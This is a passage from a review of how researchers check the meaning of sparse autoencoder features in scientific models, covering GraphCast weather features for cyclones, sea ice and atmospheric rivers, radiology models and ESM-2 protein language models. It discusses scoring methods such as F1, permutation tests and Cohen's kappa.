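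The simplest way to avoid an inflated score is to choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on another. For weather, the two parts should be different years, because data from neighbouring nodes and successive hours are nearly identical. MacMillan and Ouellette used the same three years, 2019 to 2021, for both steps, so their score of 0.48 may be somewhat too high.

Chance can't explain most of the overlap, though. A feature active on 22 random nodes would overlap a 20-node storm by 0.01 nodes on average, and the observed overlap was 10. A search can also fail to find a good match. For blocking highs, the best F1 in any of their dictionaries was 0.1.

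A permutation test estimates how high the best feature could score by luck. The researcher shuffles the labels, for example by pairing each week's feature maps with the storms of a different week in the same season, then repeats the whole search and records the top score. Doing this 1,000 times gives 1,000 top scores produced without any real link between features and storms. If the top score on the real data is higher than nearly all of them, luck is an unlikely explanation.

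A permutation test that retests only the best-matching feature ignores the thousands of others it was chosen from. Shuffling single nodes or hours breaks up the storms, which makes chance matches look rarer than they are. Researchers used a permutation test on features in the fluid model Walrus that seemed to track enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls.

Neither testing on held-out images nor shuffling the labels protects against a confound. If every collapsed lung in the dataset appears with a chest drain, the two also appear together in the held-out images. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the lung and the drain, so it can't show which one the feature detects.

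### Catalogues as judgements

Kim and colleagues (2025) produced the labels used for the cyclone score by crowdsourcing outlines of cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking events in decades of weather data. A cyclone has no sharp edge, so each outline depends on where someone decided to draw it.

*GAIA* (Akbari Asanjan, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a study of a model for satellite images, used rules instead. Its cyclone masks are discs around the storm's recorded centre, with a radius that depends on the storm's intensity. A feature that marked only the inner half of each disc's area would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If the rule set a smaller radius, the same feature could have an F1 of 1.

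Atmospheric rivers can be defined in even more ways. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues took their river masks from a single algorithm, tARget, which detects strong transport of water vapour. Other algorithms use different thresholds for moisture, length and shape. The Atmospheric River Tracking Method Intercomparison Project compared many such methods on the same weather data and found that their estimates of how often the rivers occur differed widely. A feature that responds to weak rivers would therefore have lower precision against a strict catalogue than against a lenient one.

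Fluid dynamics researchers call vortices and similar patterns coherent structures, but MacMillan and Ouellette note considerable debate over what qualifies. Some definitions require a patch of fluid to stay together as it moves, while others require motion that has a compact description or is easy to predict. MacMillan and Ouellette conclude that the right definition depends largely on context, which makes it hard to call a fluid feature wrong.

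Medicine has a standard way to measure such disagreement. Cohen's kappa compares how often two experts agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two pathologists each call half of the slides positive, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 80%, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In *Finding Holes*, a study of prostate cancer, nine pathologists looked for the cribriform pattern, in which tumour glands have sieve-like holes, on 88 slides. Each pathologist's average kappa with the others was between 0.35 and 0.62. The pathologist who had labelled the training data for the study's AI model averaged 0.61, so a feature that copied those labels perfectly would still often disagree with the other eight.

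One way to handle disagreement among specialists is to keep it in the labels. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, used prostate samples on which three pathologists had each outlined the tissue patterns. They trained their SAE further so that small sets of features would predict what fraction of the pathologists had marked each spot. This named 69 of the SAE's 2,048 features. Because the names partly result from the extra training, they are weaker evidence that the SAE had already learned these patterns before it.

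### Descriptions tested on new cases

No catalogue covers everything that thousands of features might respond to, so researchers have a language model describe each feature. They then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on inputs the language model hadn't seen. They use similar methods for protein features.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, used language models to describe features of MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from 50 examples. To test the description, a language model used it to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 other examples, half of which activated the feature where possible. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.75 for only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%). For 46%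 of features, the score was below 0.5, the score for random guessing.

These scores aren't comparable with the 0.48 for cyclones, because F1 depends on how rare the positive cases are. On a test set with equal numbers of storm and non-storm nodes, the feature in the worked example would score 0.67. A description that always predicted "active" would also score 0.67 on a balanced set, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Many of the MAIRA-2 descriptions predicted "active" too often. Their recall was consistently higher than their precision, and 17 features shared a description about comparing current and earlier images.

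A low score might mean that the feature is meaningless, or just that GPT-4o described it badly. Bouzid and colleagues doubted that models like GPT-4o could read X-rays reliably, so they gave it only text. It therefore couldn't describe anything visible only in the image. They also tested descriptions only on inputs where the feature was inactive or in the strongest fifth of its range, so a good score is little evidence that a description fits weaker activity.

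An intruder test checks whether the examples that activate a feature have something in common, without needing a description of the feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to a model of protein structure. The judge sees five stretches of protein, four that activate the feature and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Of 141 features, 61 beat chance at the 5% level, though about seven would do so by luck, and the study also uses a stricter threshold of 50% accuracy. When a feature passes, a specialist still has to work out what its examples share.

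Fluent descriptions should also be compared with a baseline. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explain tissue classifiers with a bank of 989 named concepts instead of an SAE. A language model turns the selected concepts into a short explanation, and another scores it against a description curated by pathologists. Explanations based on randomly chosen concepts had an average F1 of 0.09. A common method that scores every concept by its similarity to the image got 0.11, which was statistically no better than random, while sparse methods reached about 0.5. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.87 with an expert's.

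### Measurements, physical laws and controls

Specialists can compare some features with an instrument's readings, which avoids arguments over outlines. MacMillan and Ouellette found two GraphCast features whose activity follows the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice extent. They claim only a correlation. Sunlight, temperature and much else also have a strong yearly cycle, so the features may be following one of those instead of sea ice. A harder test would remove the average seasonal cycle and check whether each feature is weaker in years with unusually little ice.

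A useful control was to train another SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. That SAE's features also had daily and yearly cycles, so a cycle alone isn't evidence that GraphCast learned anything. The most active features from the trained model looked much more like weather, while those from the random copy mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

Researchers can use physical laws to check a feature's meaning without labels. Around a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward forces on the rotating wind. If a researcher strengthens a cyclone feature and the forecast pressure and wind change together in the right proportion, the feature probably does more than change wind speed. However, later layers may have produced this balance by correcting an unrealistic change, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge. Other laws are less specific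 to cyclones. For example, gravity and the vertical pressure difference approximately balance almost everywhere, so a forecast could satisfy that law even if its cyclone were badly wrong.

A matched control accounts for nuisance variables, which affect the result but are not what the researcher wants to study. Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the named features for each cancer pattern before passing the SAE's output to their grading network. This eliminated 49% to 98% of the network's predictions of that pattern. Removing any set of active features might reduce these predictions, so they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each matched to the named set in size and activity. The named set had the largest effect every time.

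Matching features by how often they are active can also hide a real difference between groups. The Boltz-1 study at first compared features that were stable across training runs with unstable ones that were active equally often, and found no difference in interpretability. But the matching had left only very active features in both groups, and almost none of those were interpretable. A broader sample did show a link between stability and interpretability, partly because features for single amino acids are inherently stable and easy to interpret.

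### When specialists rate the features

Few studies have asked specialists to judge SAE features directly, and those that did used small panels. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on networks that use intensive-care records to predict outcomes such as death. A language model labelled the features, and four clinicians rated 30 of the labels from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40, but weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.11 to 0.47. When nearly all ratings are 4 or 5, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if the raters are never far apart. The clinicians seem to have agreed that the labels were good, but not on which were better.

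For comparison, two interpretability researchers rated descriptions of 40 language-model features in *From Input to Output* (2026), and their ratings agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.84. The sample deliberately included low, medium and high scores, which makes a high kappa easier to reach.

A plausible label can still be wrong. Yeo and colleagues also designed their SAE to make features readable, using a penalty that pushes each feature towards a single body system, such as the kidneys or the lungs. Without the parts of the design that organise features by time and body system, a measure of how well features kept to one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. In a separate test, explanations of individual predictions were better when based on the labelled features than on single measurements, but most of that advantage disappeared when they removed the labels.

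Asking experts to predict when a feature will be active is a stricter test of its description than asking whether the description sounds plausible. In *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), five medical experts used written descriptions to predict whether features would be active, and 27 of their 30 predictions were right. However, the features came from the 60 with the best-scoring descriptions, and the model is a text encoder for medical search, so its features can be read in the same way as a language model's.

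SAE-Rad went through a different kind of expert review. For a new X-ray, Claude combines the labels of the active features into a report, so bad labels should produce bad reports. On an automated score covering 14 common findings, SAE-Rad scored 34.3 out of 100, compared with 25.5 for copying the report of the most similar training image and 41.6 for MAIRA-2. The labels therefore contain information about the images. But Claude could also use the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier reports. In a smaller test, these raised a score for factual accuracy from 32.7 to 38.5, so the features account for only part of SAE-Rad's performance.

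One radiologist then reviewed the reports that SAE-Rad, a rival model called CheXagent, and the copying method produced for ten X-rays, without knowing which method had produced each report. The radiologist was at grade ST3, the third year of specialist training in Britain.

| | SAE-Rad | CheXagent | Copied report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 59 | 62 | 44 |
| Edited or deleted | 45 (76%) | 52 (84%) | 35 (80%) |
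| Clinically significant errors | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Abdulaal and colleagues present this as a clear advantage for SAE-Rad, but a difference of a few sentences across ten X-rays could easily be chance. Agreement between readers also can't be measured, because there was only one. The radiologist judged reports rather than features, so the review doesn't show whether a wrong sentence came from the image network, the SAE, the label or Claude's writing.

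*Morphology-based cytogenetic risk prediction in multiple myeloma from bone marrow smears* has a better design, although it doesn't involve an SAE. Two blood pathologists rated how plausible it was that the cells an AI model had focused on were relevant to the diagnosis. They also rated random cells from the same patients. The two kinds of cells were mixed together, and the pathologists didn't know which were which. The same design would suit GraphCast. Forecasters could rate how well a label fits maps of its own feature and maps of another feature that is active equally often in the same regions.

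## What do the features of weather and precipitation models respond to?

Feature labels are easiest to check in a network with a few inputs, each with a name and a unit. King, Pettersen and colleagues (2025) worked with simple multilayer perceptrons in *Leveraging Sparse Autoencoders to Reveal Interpretable Features in Geophysical Models*. One network classified precipitation, and another estimated how fast snow was falling.

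Neurons in these small networks were often polysemantic. One sign of this is sensitivity to many inputs. King and colleagues trained a regularised SAE, whose loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error, and its features were sensitive to 33% fewer inputs on average than the neurons.

This count is only a rough guide to meaning. A feature for wet snow has to depend on several inputs, so it would look less clean than a feature for temperature alone. Sparse features are also off most of the time, and they don't respond to small changes in any input while off, so some of the fall could come from sparsity itself.

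The individual features are more convincing. In the precipitation classifier, some responded to thresholds in temperature or fall speed. A meteorologist would use these quantities to tell rain from snow, because snow melts as the air warms past freezing and raindrops fall several times faster than most snowflakes. Thresholds also suit an SAE, because each feature's learned offset can keep it at zero until the signal is strong enough. In the snowfall network, features were related to particle concentration and to vertical structures in the radar data.

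These are textbook quantities, so the study is more a check on the method than a discovery. The same check is much harder on GraphCast because nobody can plot a feature against all 474 inputs at each of about a million grid points.

### Why the cycles come in halves

MacMillan and Ouellette averaged each feature's strength over the globe at every six-hourly step and computed a power spectrum, which shows how much of a series' variation occurs at each frequency. The average spectrum across all features peaked at periods of a day, half a day, a year and half a year.

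The daily and yearly peaks are no surprise, but the half periods need explaining. Imagine a feature that is active over two equally large deserts on opposite sides of the Earth, in proportion to the height of the sun. At noon in one desert it is midnight in the other. A feature's strength can't go below zero, so with t in hours the total is

max(0, cos(2πt/24)) + max(0, −cos(2πt/24)) = |cos(2πt/24)|

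A feature that is strong at noon in two deserts 12 hours apart peaks twice a day, although each desert has only one noon. If feature strengths could be negative, the two deserts would cancel out and there would be no cycle. Similarly, a feature for polar winds may be strong in the northern winter and again six months later in the southern winter.

A feature can have a half-daily peak without being active on both sides of the globe. A single desert's signal is flat all night and curved by day, which gives it a half-daily component about 42% as large as the daily one. Surface pressure in the tropics also has a real half-daily cycle, a tide driven by the sun's heat.

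Six-hourly data also can't show cycles shorter than half a day, and they make an eight-hour cycle look exactly like a daily one. The spectrum is most useful for choosing which features to map, especially since features from an untrained GraphCast also have daily and yearly cycles.

### Deserts, rain and forests

MacMillan and Ouellette mapped features that were strongly active and followed a daily or yearly cycle. They describe the daily ones as a mix of interpretable and less interpretable patterns.

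| Feature | Where and when it is active | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 655 | Deserts, shifting with the seasons | Surface heating |
| 342 | Very dry land, early in the morning | Possibly surface heating |
| 3103 | Ocean basins, early in the morning | None given |
| 3614 | The tropical rain belt | High rainfall |
| 2359 | Especially dry parts of the ocean | Low rainfall |
| 356 | The Amazon by day, and Indonesia and Africa in their own daylight | Rainforest |

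The tropical rain belt, or intertropical convergence zone, is where the trade winds of the two hemispheres meet and the air rises. A meteorologist would describe wet and dry anomalies with one number that can be positive or negative. An SAE needs two features because a feature's strength can't be negative, which may be why features 3614 and 2359 look like opposites.

The labels come from looking at maps, and they are imprecise. MacMillan and Ouellette describe feature 342 as active in the early morning in one passage and in the daytime in another. The rainforest label has a more serious problem, because a feature for "rainforest" would produce the same map as a feature for "these three regions in daylight". Forests don't move, and GraphCast receives the location of every grid point.

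A more systematic approach is to check which weather variables are unusual wherever a feature is active. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, did this for the same SAE, using eight variables from ERA5 and 24 separate periods. For feature f and variable m, they computed

A(f, m) = average of (m − mean of m) / (standard deviation of m)

over the nodes and times at which f is active. If A is 2 for upward motion, the air where the feature is active rises two standard deviations faster than average. This gave a label for feature 2401, convection (the rising of warm, moist air in storms), and one for feature 3316, low-level vorticity (the spin of the air near the surface).

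The method needs no catalogue of events, so it can be applied to any feature. But many weather variables change together. A thunderstorm brings rising air, moisture and cloud at once, so naming a feature after just one of them is partly arbitrary. Gu and Last stress that their labels are only statistical associations and don't show that a feature represents the variable in its name.

Comparing with the global average is also a problem because a feature for the Amazon would score as warm and humid even on an ordinary day there. One remedy is to compare each place with its own normal conditions for the time of year, as Liu and colleagues did for air pressure. They subtracted an average over 1979–2019 for the same hour of the day, using dates within 30 days of the target and giving the nearest dates the most weight. A feature that marked only a place and a season would then show no anomaly on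 average.

Not every feature has a weather label to find. Some mark fixed places, such as land, and the grid-locked ones follow GraphCast's own mesh.

### The sea-ice features

The most surprising features in the catalogue are the two for sea ice, 1710 for the Arctic and 1437 for the Antarctic, because GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent. MacMillan and Ouellette compared them with the Sea Ice Index, a record kept by the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. They suggest that the model infers ice extent from the weather.

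This is physically plausible. Sea ice insulates the air from the ocean, so winter air over ice can be far colder than air over open water nearby. The physical model behind ERA5 accounts for sea ice, so the ice affects the temperatures that GraphCast learns from. Inferring where the ice is would help a model forecast polar temperatures.

Another, less interesting explanation is that the feature combines the time of year with location, both of which GraphCast receives as inputs. Such a feature could reproduce the average yearly cycle of the ice with no information about the ice itself. Suppose the average cycle accounts for 95% of the variance in ice extent and differences between years account for the other 5%. A feature that followed only the average cycle would still have a correlation of √0.95, or about 0.97, with the true extent, and the two curves would be hard to tell apart on a graph.

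Arctic sea ice is most extensive in March, about three months after the darkest part of winter, so a feature that matches its yearly cycle isn't just tracking darkness. But the feature could still be tracking the temperature of the ocean surface, which is also coldest in late winter, or the time of year, since GraphCast can combine its calendar inputs to produce a yearly cycle that peaks in any month.

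Removing the average seasonal cycle and looking at unusual years would control for the time of year but not for temperature, because years with little ice tend to be warm. A better test would compare nodes at the same latitude on the same date, some over ice and some over open water. If the feature was active only over the ice, and its edge moved when the ice edge moved, the time of year couldn't explain it. Air temperature still might, and separating its effect from that of ice would require comparing nodes with similar air temperatures, with and without ice. MacMillan and Ouellette say that a fuller account would need a causal analysis.

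### A probe with one input

For cyclones there is a catalogue to compare with. The logistic probe that MacMillan and Ouellette fitted to each feature has a single input, the feature's strength α at a node:

p = σ(aα + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only a and b, and every feature gets its own pair. With only these two parameters, the probe can't combine several features into a cyclone detector, so a good score has to come from the feature itself.

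The difficulty is that for every node inside a cyclone there are about 10,000 outside. With an ordinary loss, a probe could do very well by giving every node a probability of 0.0001. The balanced loss prevents this:

L = −(1/2N₁) Σ log p − (1/2N₀) Σ log(1 − p)

The left-hand sum runs over the N₁ storm nodes and the right-hand sum over the N₀ others. Each group has half the weight in the loss, so an error on one storm node adds as much to the loss as the same error on 10,000 ordinary nodes. A probe that gives every node the same probability now does best with 0.5. To do better, it must tell the two groups apart.

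With this weighting, p is the probability of a storm in an imaginary atmosphere where half of all nodes are inside one. In the real atmosphere, a node with p = 0.5 has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in a storm. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe will produce a huge number of false alarms unless the feature is almost never active outside storms.

The best cyclone feature, number 3243, has an F1 of 0.48, which is more impressive than it looks because storm nodes are so rare. If precision and recall were both 0.48, the probe would flag 48% of storm nodes and only about 0.005% of the rest, making a storm node over 9,000 times as likely to be flagged as any other node.

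The best single neuron scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call essentially random. This slightly understates its performance, since flagging every node on Earth would score 0.0002. The comparison also favours the features, because a feature is exactly zero at most nodes, which gives the probe a natural cut-off. A neuron has some value everywhere, and a cut-off suited to balanced data will flag many ordinary nodes. Choosing the cut-off to maximise F1 might raise the neuron's score, but it would probably still be far below the features' scores, because a map of the neuron's average activity looks little like a map of where cyclones occur.

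Mapped, feature 3243 appears to respond to tropical cyclones. It is active in all the major cyclone basins, and it followed Hurricane Ida to landfall in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis through the Pacific in 2019. It also tends to activate more strongly in stronger storms.

### One storm, several features

Liu and colleagues tested whether GraphCast represents a cyclone with one feature by comparing features with each storm's position, intensity and surrounding pattern of low pressure. They trained their own SAEs, so their feature numbers don't correspond to those in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary. Feature 1710, for example, tracks Arctic ice in that dictionary but is one of the leading cyclone features in Liu and colleagues' work.

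Liu and colleagues' best match for storm position was feature 613, with a median F1 of 0.512. This is close to 0.48, but the two scores measure different things. Liu and colleagues used no probe and counted the feature as active wherever its strength was above zero. They calculated F1 at each of 2,115 time steps and took the median. They also outlined each storm by the reach of its 34-knot winds instead of using crowdsourced outlines.

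The same feature also tends to be strongest where the pressure is lowest, with a median rank correlation of 0.644 between its strength and the depth of the low pressure. This suggests that it is more than an on-off signal.

Feature 613's match with Hurricane Dorian in 2019 changed over the storm's life, which the median does not show. In late August, when Dorian was in the catalogue but still developing, the feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. On 1 September, when Dorian was mature and extremely intense, F1 reached 0.846. The feature faded near the end, while the storm was still in the catalogue. "Well-organised cyclone" may therefore be a better label for the feature than "cyclone". This would also explain some of the errors in the overall score, because a catalogue includes storms from their disorganised beginnings to their decay.

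Other features matched cyclones less well, with median F1 scores of 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154 for the next three. To measure how widely each property was spread over the dictionary, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of features:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score for that property. N is 10 if ten features have equal shares, and 1 if a single feature has the whole score. N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure pattern was much more concentrated, with an N of about 4.4.

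We probably can't learn much about GraphCast from the figure for intensity. Liu and colleagues rescaled storm intensity and feature strength to run from 0 to 1, measured the distance between them, and credited a feature for being closer to storm intensity than a feature that is always zero. A feature that stayed at 0.25 would get credit without rising when a storm strengthened, because many storms have a rescaled intensity near 0.25. Correlating feature strength with storm intensity would be a stricter test.

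Of the four features that best matched storm position, two were strongest where the pressure was lowest. The other two had the opposite pattern, which suggests that they respond more to a storm's outskirts than to its core. Different features may therefore represent different aspects of a storm. The features that Gu and Last labelled as convection and low-level vorticity fit this interpretation, since both processes are central to how a cyclone intensifies. Each node has 32 active features at a time, so several could describe the same storm. Under this interpretation, feature 3243 represents the aspect that best matches the outline in a catalogue. How the features divide up a storm may depend partly on the SAE. Liu and colleagues found that the leading features changed when they retrained it, although the overall pattern remained.

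### Atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are a harder test because they look so much like something simpler. They carry most of the water vapour moving towards the poles across the mid-latitudes, as Lam and colleagues note, and bring between 30% and 65% of the yearly precipitation on the US West Coast. The usual measure of their strength is integrated vapour transport, or IVT:

IVT = (1/g) √((∫ q u dp)² + (∫ q v dp)²)

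Here q is specific humidity, u and v are the eastward and northward winds, p is pressure and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The integrals add up the moisture carried by the wind at every height. GraphCast receives humidity and wind but not IVT, so a feature that tracked IVT would show that the model had combined humidity with wind. We would learn much less from a feature that tracked only moisture, since humidity is already an input.

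In MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary, feature 1006 had the highest F1 for atmospheric rivers, but they show the runner-up, feature 1820, because the top-scoring features were active in far fewer places. The feature that best matches a catalogue of rivers is therefore not always the one that looks most like a river on a map. Feature 1820 was strongly active where IVT was high during a February 2019 "Pineapple Express", a type of atmospheric river that carries moisture to the western United States. They also mapped the total water in the air, and argue that the feature doesn't respond to moisture alone.

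One event is weak evidence that the feature responds to moisture transport rather than to moisture alone. A better test would compare places with equally moist air, some with strong winds and some nearly still. The tropics have plenty of moist air outside atmospheric rivers, and a transport feature should mostly not respond to it.

The river features scored lower than the best cyclone features, and a single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, higher than the best river feature in one of the SAEs. Using an SAE therefore helps much less with rivers than with cyclones. Part of the neuron's success may come from how common rivers are. If they covered 5% of the globe, flagging every node would already give an F1 of about 0.1, compared with 0.0002 for cyclones.

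According to Liu and colleagues' summary of *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), GraphCast has features that track the intensity of an atmospheric river, and these persist through the layers of the processor. This is a stronger result than finding features that only detect rivers, because tracking intensity requires putting weak and strong rivers in the right order. It also fits the linear representation hypothesis. However, the features may still be responding to moisture rather than intensity itself, because stronger rivers usually hold more water vapour as well as moving it faster.

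Persistence across layers is less surprising, because GraphCast's layers only add to a node's vector, so a direction that appears early stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Liu and colleagues found cyclone features in all 16 layers too. Persistence makes it less likely that a river feature is an accident of one layer's SAE, but it isn't evidence that later layers use the feature.

MacMillan and Ouellette don't explain why their search failed for blocking highs, but the definition of a block may be the reason. Meteorologists usually require the high to stay in place for several days, and GraphCast receives only two weather states, six hours apart. It can represent a strong, slow-moving high, but it can't determine from these inputs how long the high has been there. By contrast, extreme heat, such as the heatwave that Cheon matched to a feature in SONNY, is visible in the temperatures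 at a single moment. A low score on blocking may therefore reflect a mismatch between the catalogue and what GraphCast needs for a six-hour forecast. A fairer test would use a catalogue of strong, slow-moving highs with no minimum duration.

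## What do the features of protein, genome and cell models respond to?

Biologists have spent decades cataloguing what the parts of proteins do, while weather researchers have no comparable catalogue. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, lists which stretches of a protein bind a metal, cross a membrane or speed up a reaction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common. A protein language model is trained to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. For the widely used ESM-2, about 15% are missing, according to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026). The training includes no labels for what a protein does, but evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that a protein's function depends on. A model that recognises a binding site can therefore predict the amino acids there better.

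### Features and neurons

In *InterPLM* (2024, later published in *Nature Methods*), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, which represents each residue with 320 numbers. Each SAE has 10,240 features. They compared every feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and counted a match if F1 was above 0.5 both on the 25,000 proteins used to find the match and on another 25,000.

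In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Much of this gap arises because the dictionary has 32 times as many features as there are neurons, and the shares are closer, at 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The number of different concepts matched, 143 for features and 15 for neurons, is more informative, but this comparison still slightly disadvantages the neurons. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as active above a cut-off, so a neuron that marked binding sites with strongly negative values would not have counted.

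In a more convincing control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds still matched single amino acids, so a feature for "glycine" is not evidence that the model learned anything.

Simon and Zou also had to adjust F1, because the features are often much narrower than the annotations. Feature 7653 is active on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect, but the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall is 0.011 and its F1 would be about 0.02. They therefore calculated recall by region, counting a region as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's F1 to 1.

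The adjustment is reasonable, but it means a label can be much less specific than the feature. There are roughly 18 matching features for every matched concept, and features that share a label can behave differently. For example, three features match the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which bring nutrients into bacteria. One is active almost only there, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins, and score 0.793 and 0.611.

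### From activation to label

To name features, Simon and Zou divided each feature's activations by the highest value it reached on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, then tried five cut-offs for "active" and kept the one with the best F1 for each concept. For example, feature 939, from the SAE for layer 4, activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif in enzymes that break down certain nucleotide compounds. That amino acid helps hold a metal ion in place.

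All but one of the proteins on which the feature was highly active had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for the same protein. This activation would normally count as a false positive, but it was correct, and the label was missing from Swiss-Prot.

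Older tools could probably have filled this gap. InterPro already contained the answer, and a reviewer of the preprint on PREreview asked whether BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, would also have found it. Simon and Zou also used a feature to predict new binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. There were no annotations to check these predictions against, and Simon and Zou say the predictions need further validation.

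Sequence similarity is also a problem for the scores. Related proteins have similar sequences and usually share annotations, so a feature that activates on a family will match any annotation its members share. Simon and Zou split their proteins at random, which can put close relatives on both sides of the split, just as randomly splitting pixels can put neighbours from one wheat field on both sides.

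The reviewers ask how features behave on related proteins that have lost the function. If a binding-site feature stays active on a protein that no longer binds anything, it is responding to ancestry. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* comes close to this test by using laboratory measurements of proteins with one amino acid changed. Proteins had lost more function when the change weakened a feature for a known concept at more positions. The SAE was not given these measurements, so the result can't come from copied annotations. It could still come from conservation, because changes to amino acids that evolution has preserved tend to do more damage, whatever those amino acids are for.

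### Descriptions written by Claude

Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. The figure of 2,548 out of 10,240 would be about 25%, but their methods count pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two concepts may count twice. For the rest, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 1,200 features, they gave Claude a table of proteins on which the feature was active to different degrees, with the active positions and the proteins' database entries. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72.

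The test proteins were spread across the feature's whole range of activation, which inflates the score, as the balanced test sets did for X-ray features. Claude also predicted only the feature's peak activation on each protein, so the test doesn't check whether a description identifies the right amino acids.

A more serious concern is that the descriptions may repeat information from the database. Claude also had the database entries for the test proteins, including free text, so if a description and an entry name the same protein family, Claude can make a good prediction without knowing anything else about the feature. Predictions were less accurate for feature 8386, which responds to a type of spiral structure that occurs in proteins with many different functions and has no annotation in Swiss-Prot. However, how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept was only weakly correlated with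 how well its description worked (0.11). Giving Claude only the sequences or structures of the test proteins, without their entries, would show how much of the 0.72 depends on the database.

Simon and Zou also tested a few features by changing them. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three features are active on such repeats. Simon and Zou took a short sequence with one glycine and a missing amino acid three places later, and strengthened these features only at the glycine. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the missing position. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. The repeat features therefore represent a pattern, though a very simple one.

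### Families, motifs and amino acids

Two other groups studied ESM-2 at about the same time. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used a much larger version, with 650 million weights. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, trained SAEs on vectors for whole proteins and on vectors for each amino acid. They also trained transcoders, which are like SAEs but reproduce a layer's output from its input.

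| | Simon and Zou | Adams and colleagues | Gujral and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector describes | Amino acid | Amino acid | Amino acid or whole protein |
| Sparsity from | L1 penalty | TopK | Sparsity constraint |
| Main sources of labels | Swiss-Prot, Claude | Protein families, inspection, linear probes | Gene Ontology, Claude |
| Typical features | Sites, motifs and domains | Family-specific and general features | Families and functions |

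Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. Its terms apply to whole proteins, so they suit a vector that represents a whole protein. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

Families were also prominent in the larger model. Adams and colleagues found a feature that is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that destroy penicillin and related antibiotics, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. They called a feature family-specific if its activity could predict membership of a family with an F1 above 0.7, after grouping the Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity to reduce the number of near copies. Family-specific features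 were most common in early to middle layers, and became more common when the SAE had a larger dictionary or allowed fewer active features. The number of family-specific features therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings.

This fits earlier work, cited by Adams and colleagues, suggesting that protein language models store common sequence patterns and do not learn the physics of folding. Features that respond to a helix in only one protein family can still be useful, but they don't represent helices in general. The model also has more general features, including some that respond to disordered regions (parts of a protein with no fixed shape) in many families and others that respond to helices only when they are buried.

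Adams and colleagues also started from properties that biologists had measured. For each property, they trained a linear probe to predict it from the SAE features, then inspected the features with the most weight. For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, these included features for nuclear localisation signals, which are short patterns that direct a protein there. For heat resistance, the probe relied mostly on how much of each amino acid a protein contained. Glutamine was one of the strongest signs of low heat resistance, and biologists already knew that heat-resistant proteins tend to have less of it.

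In early layers, a probe trained on SAE features predicted helices from proline, an amino acid that often occurs at their ends. The SAE features revealed this shortcut, which could go unnoticed in a probe trained on raw activation vectors. Probes on SAE features were about as accurate as probes on the raw vectors.

### A description for every feature

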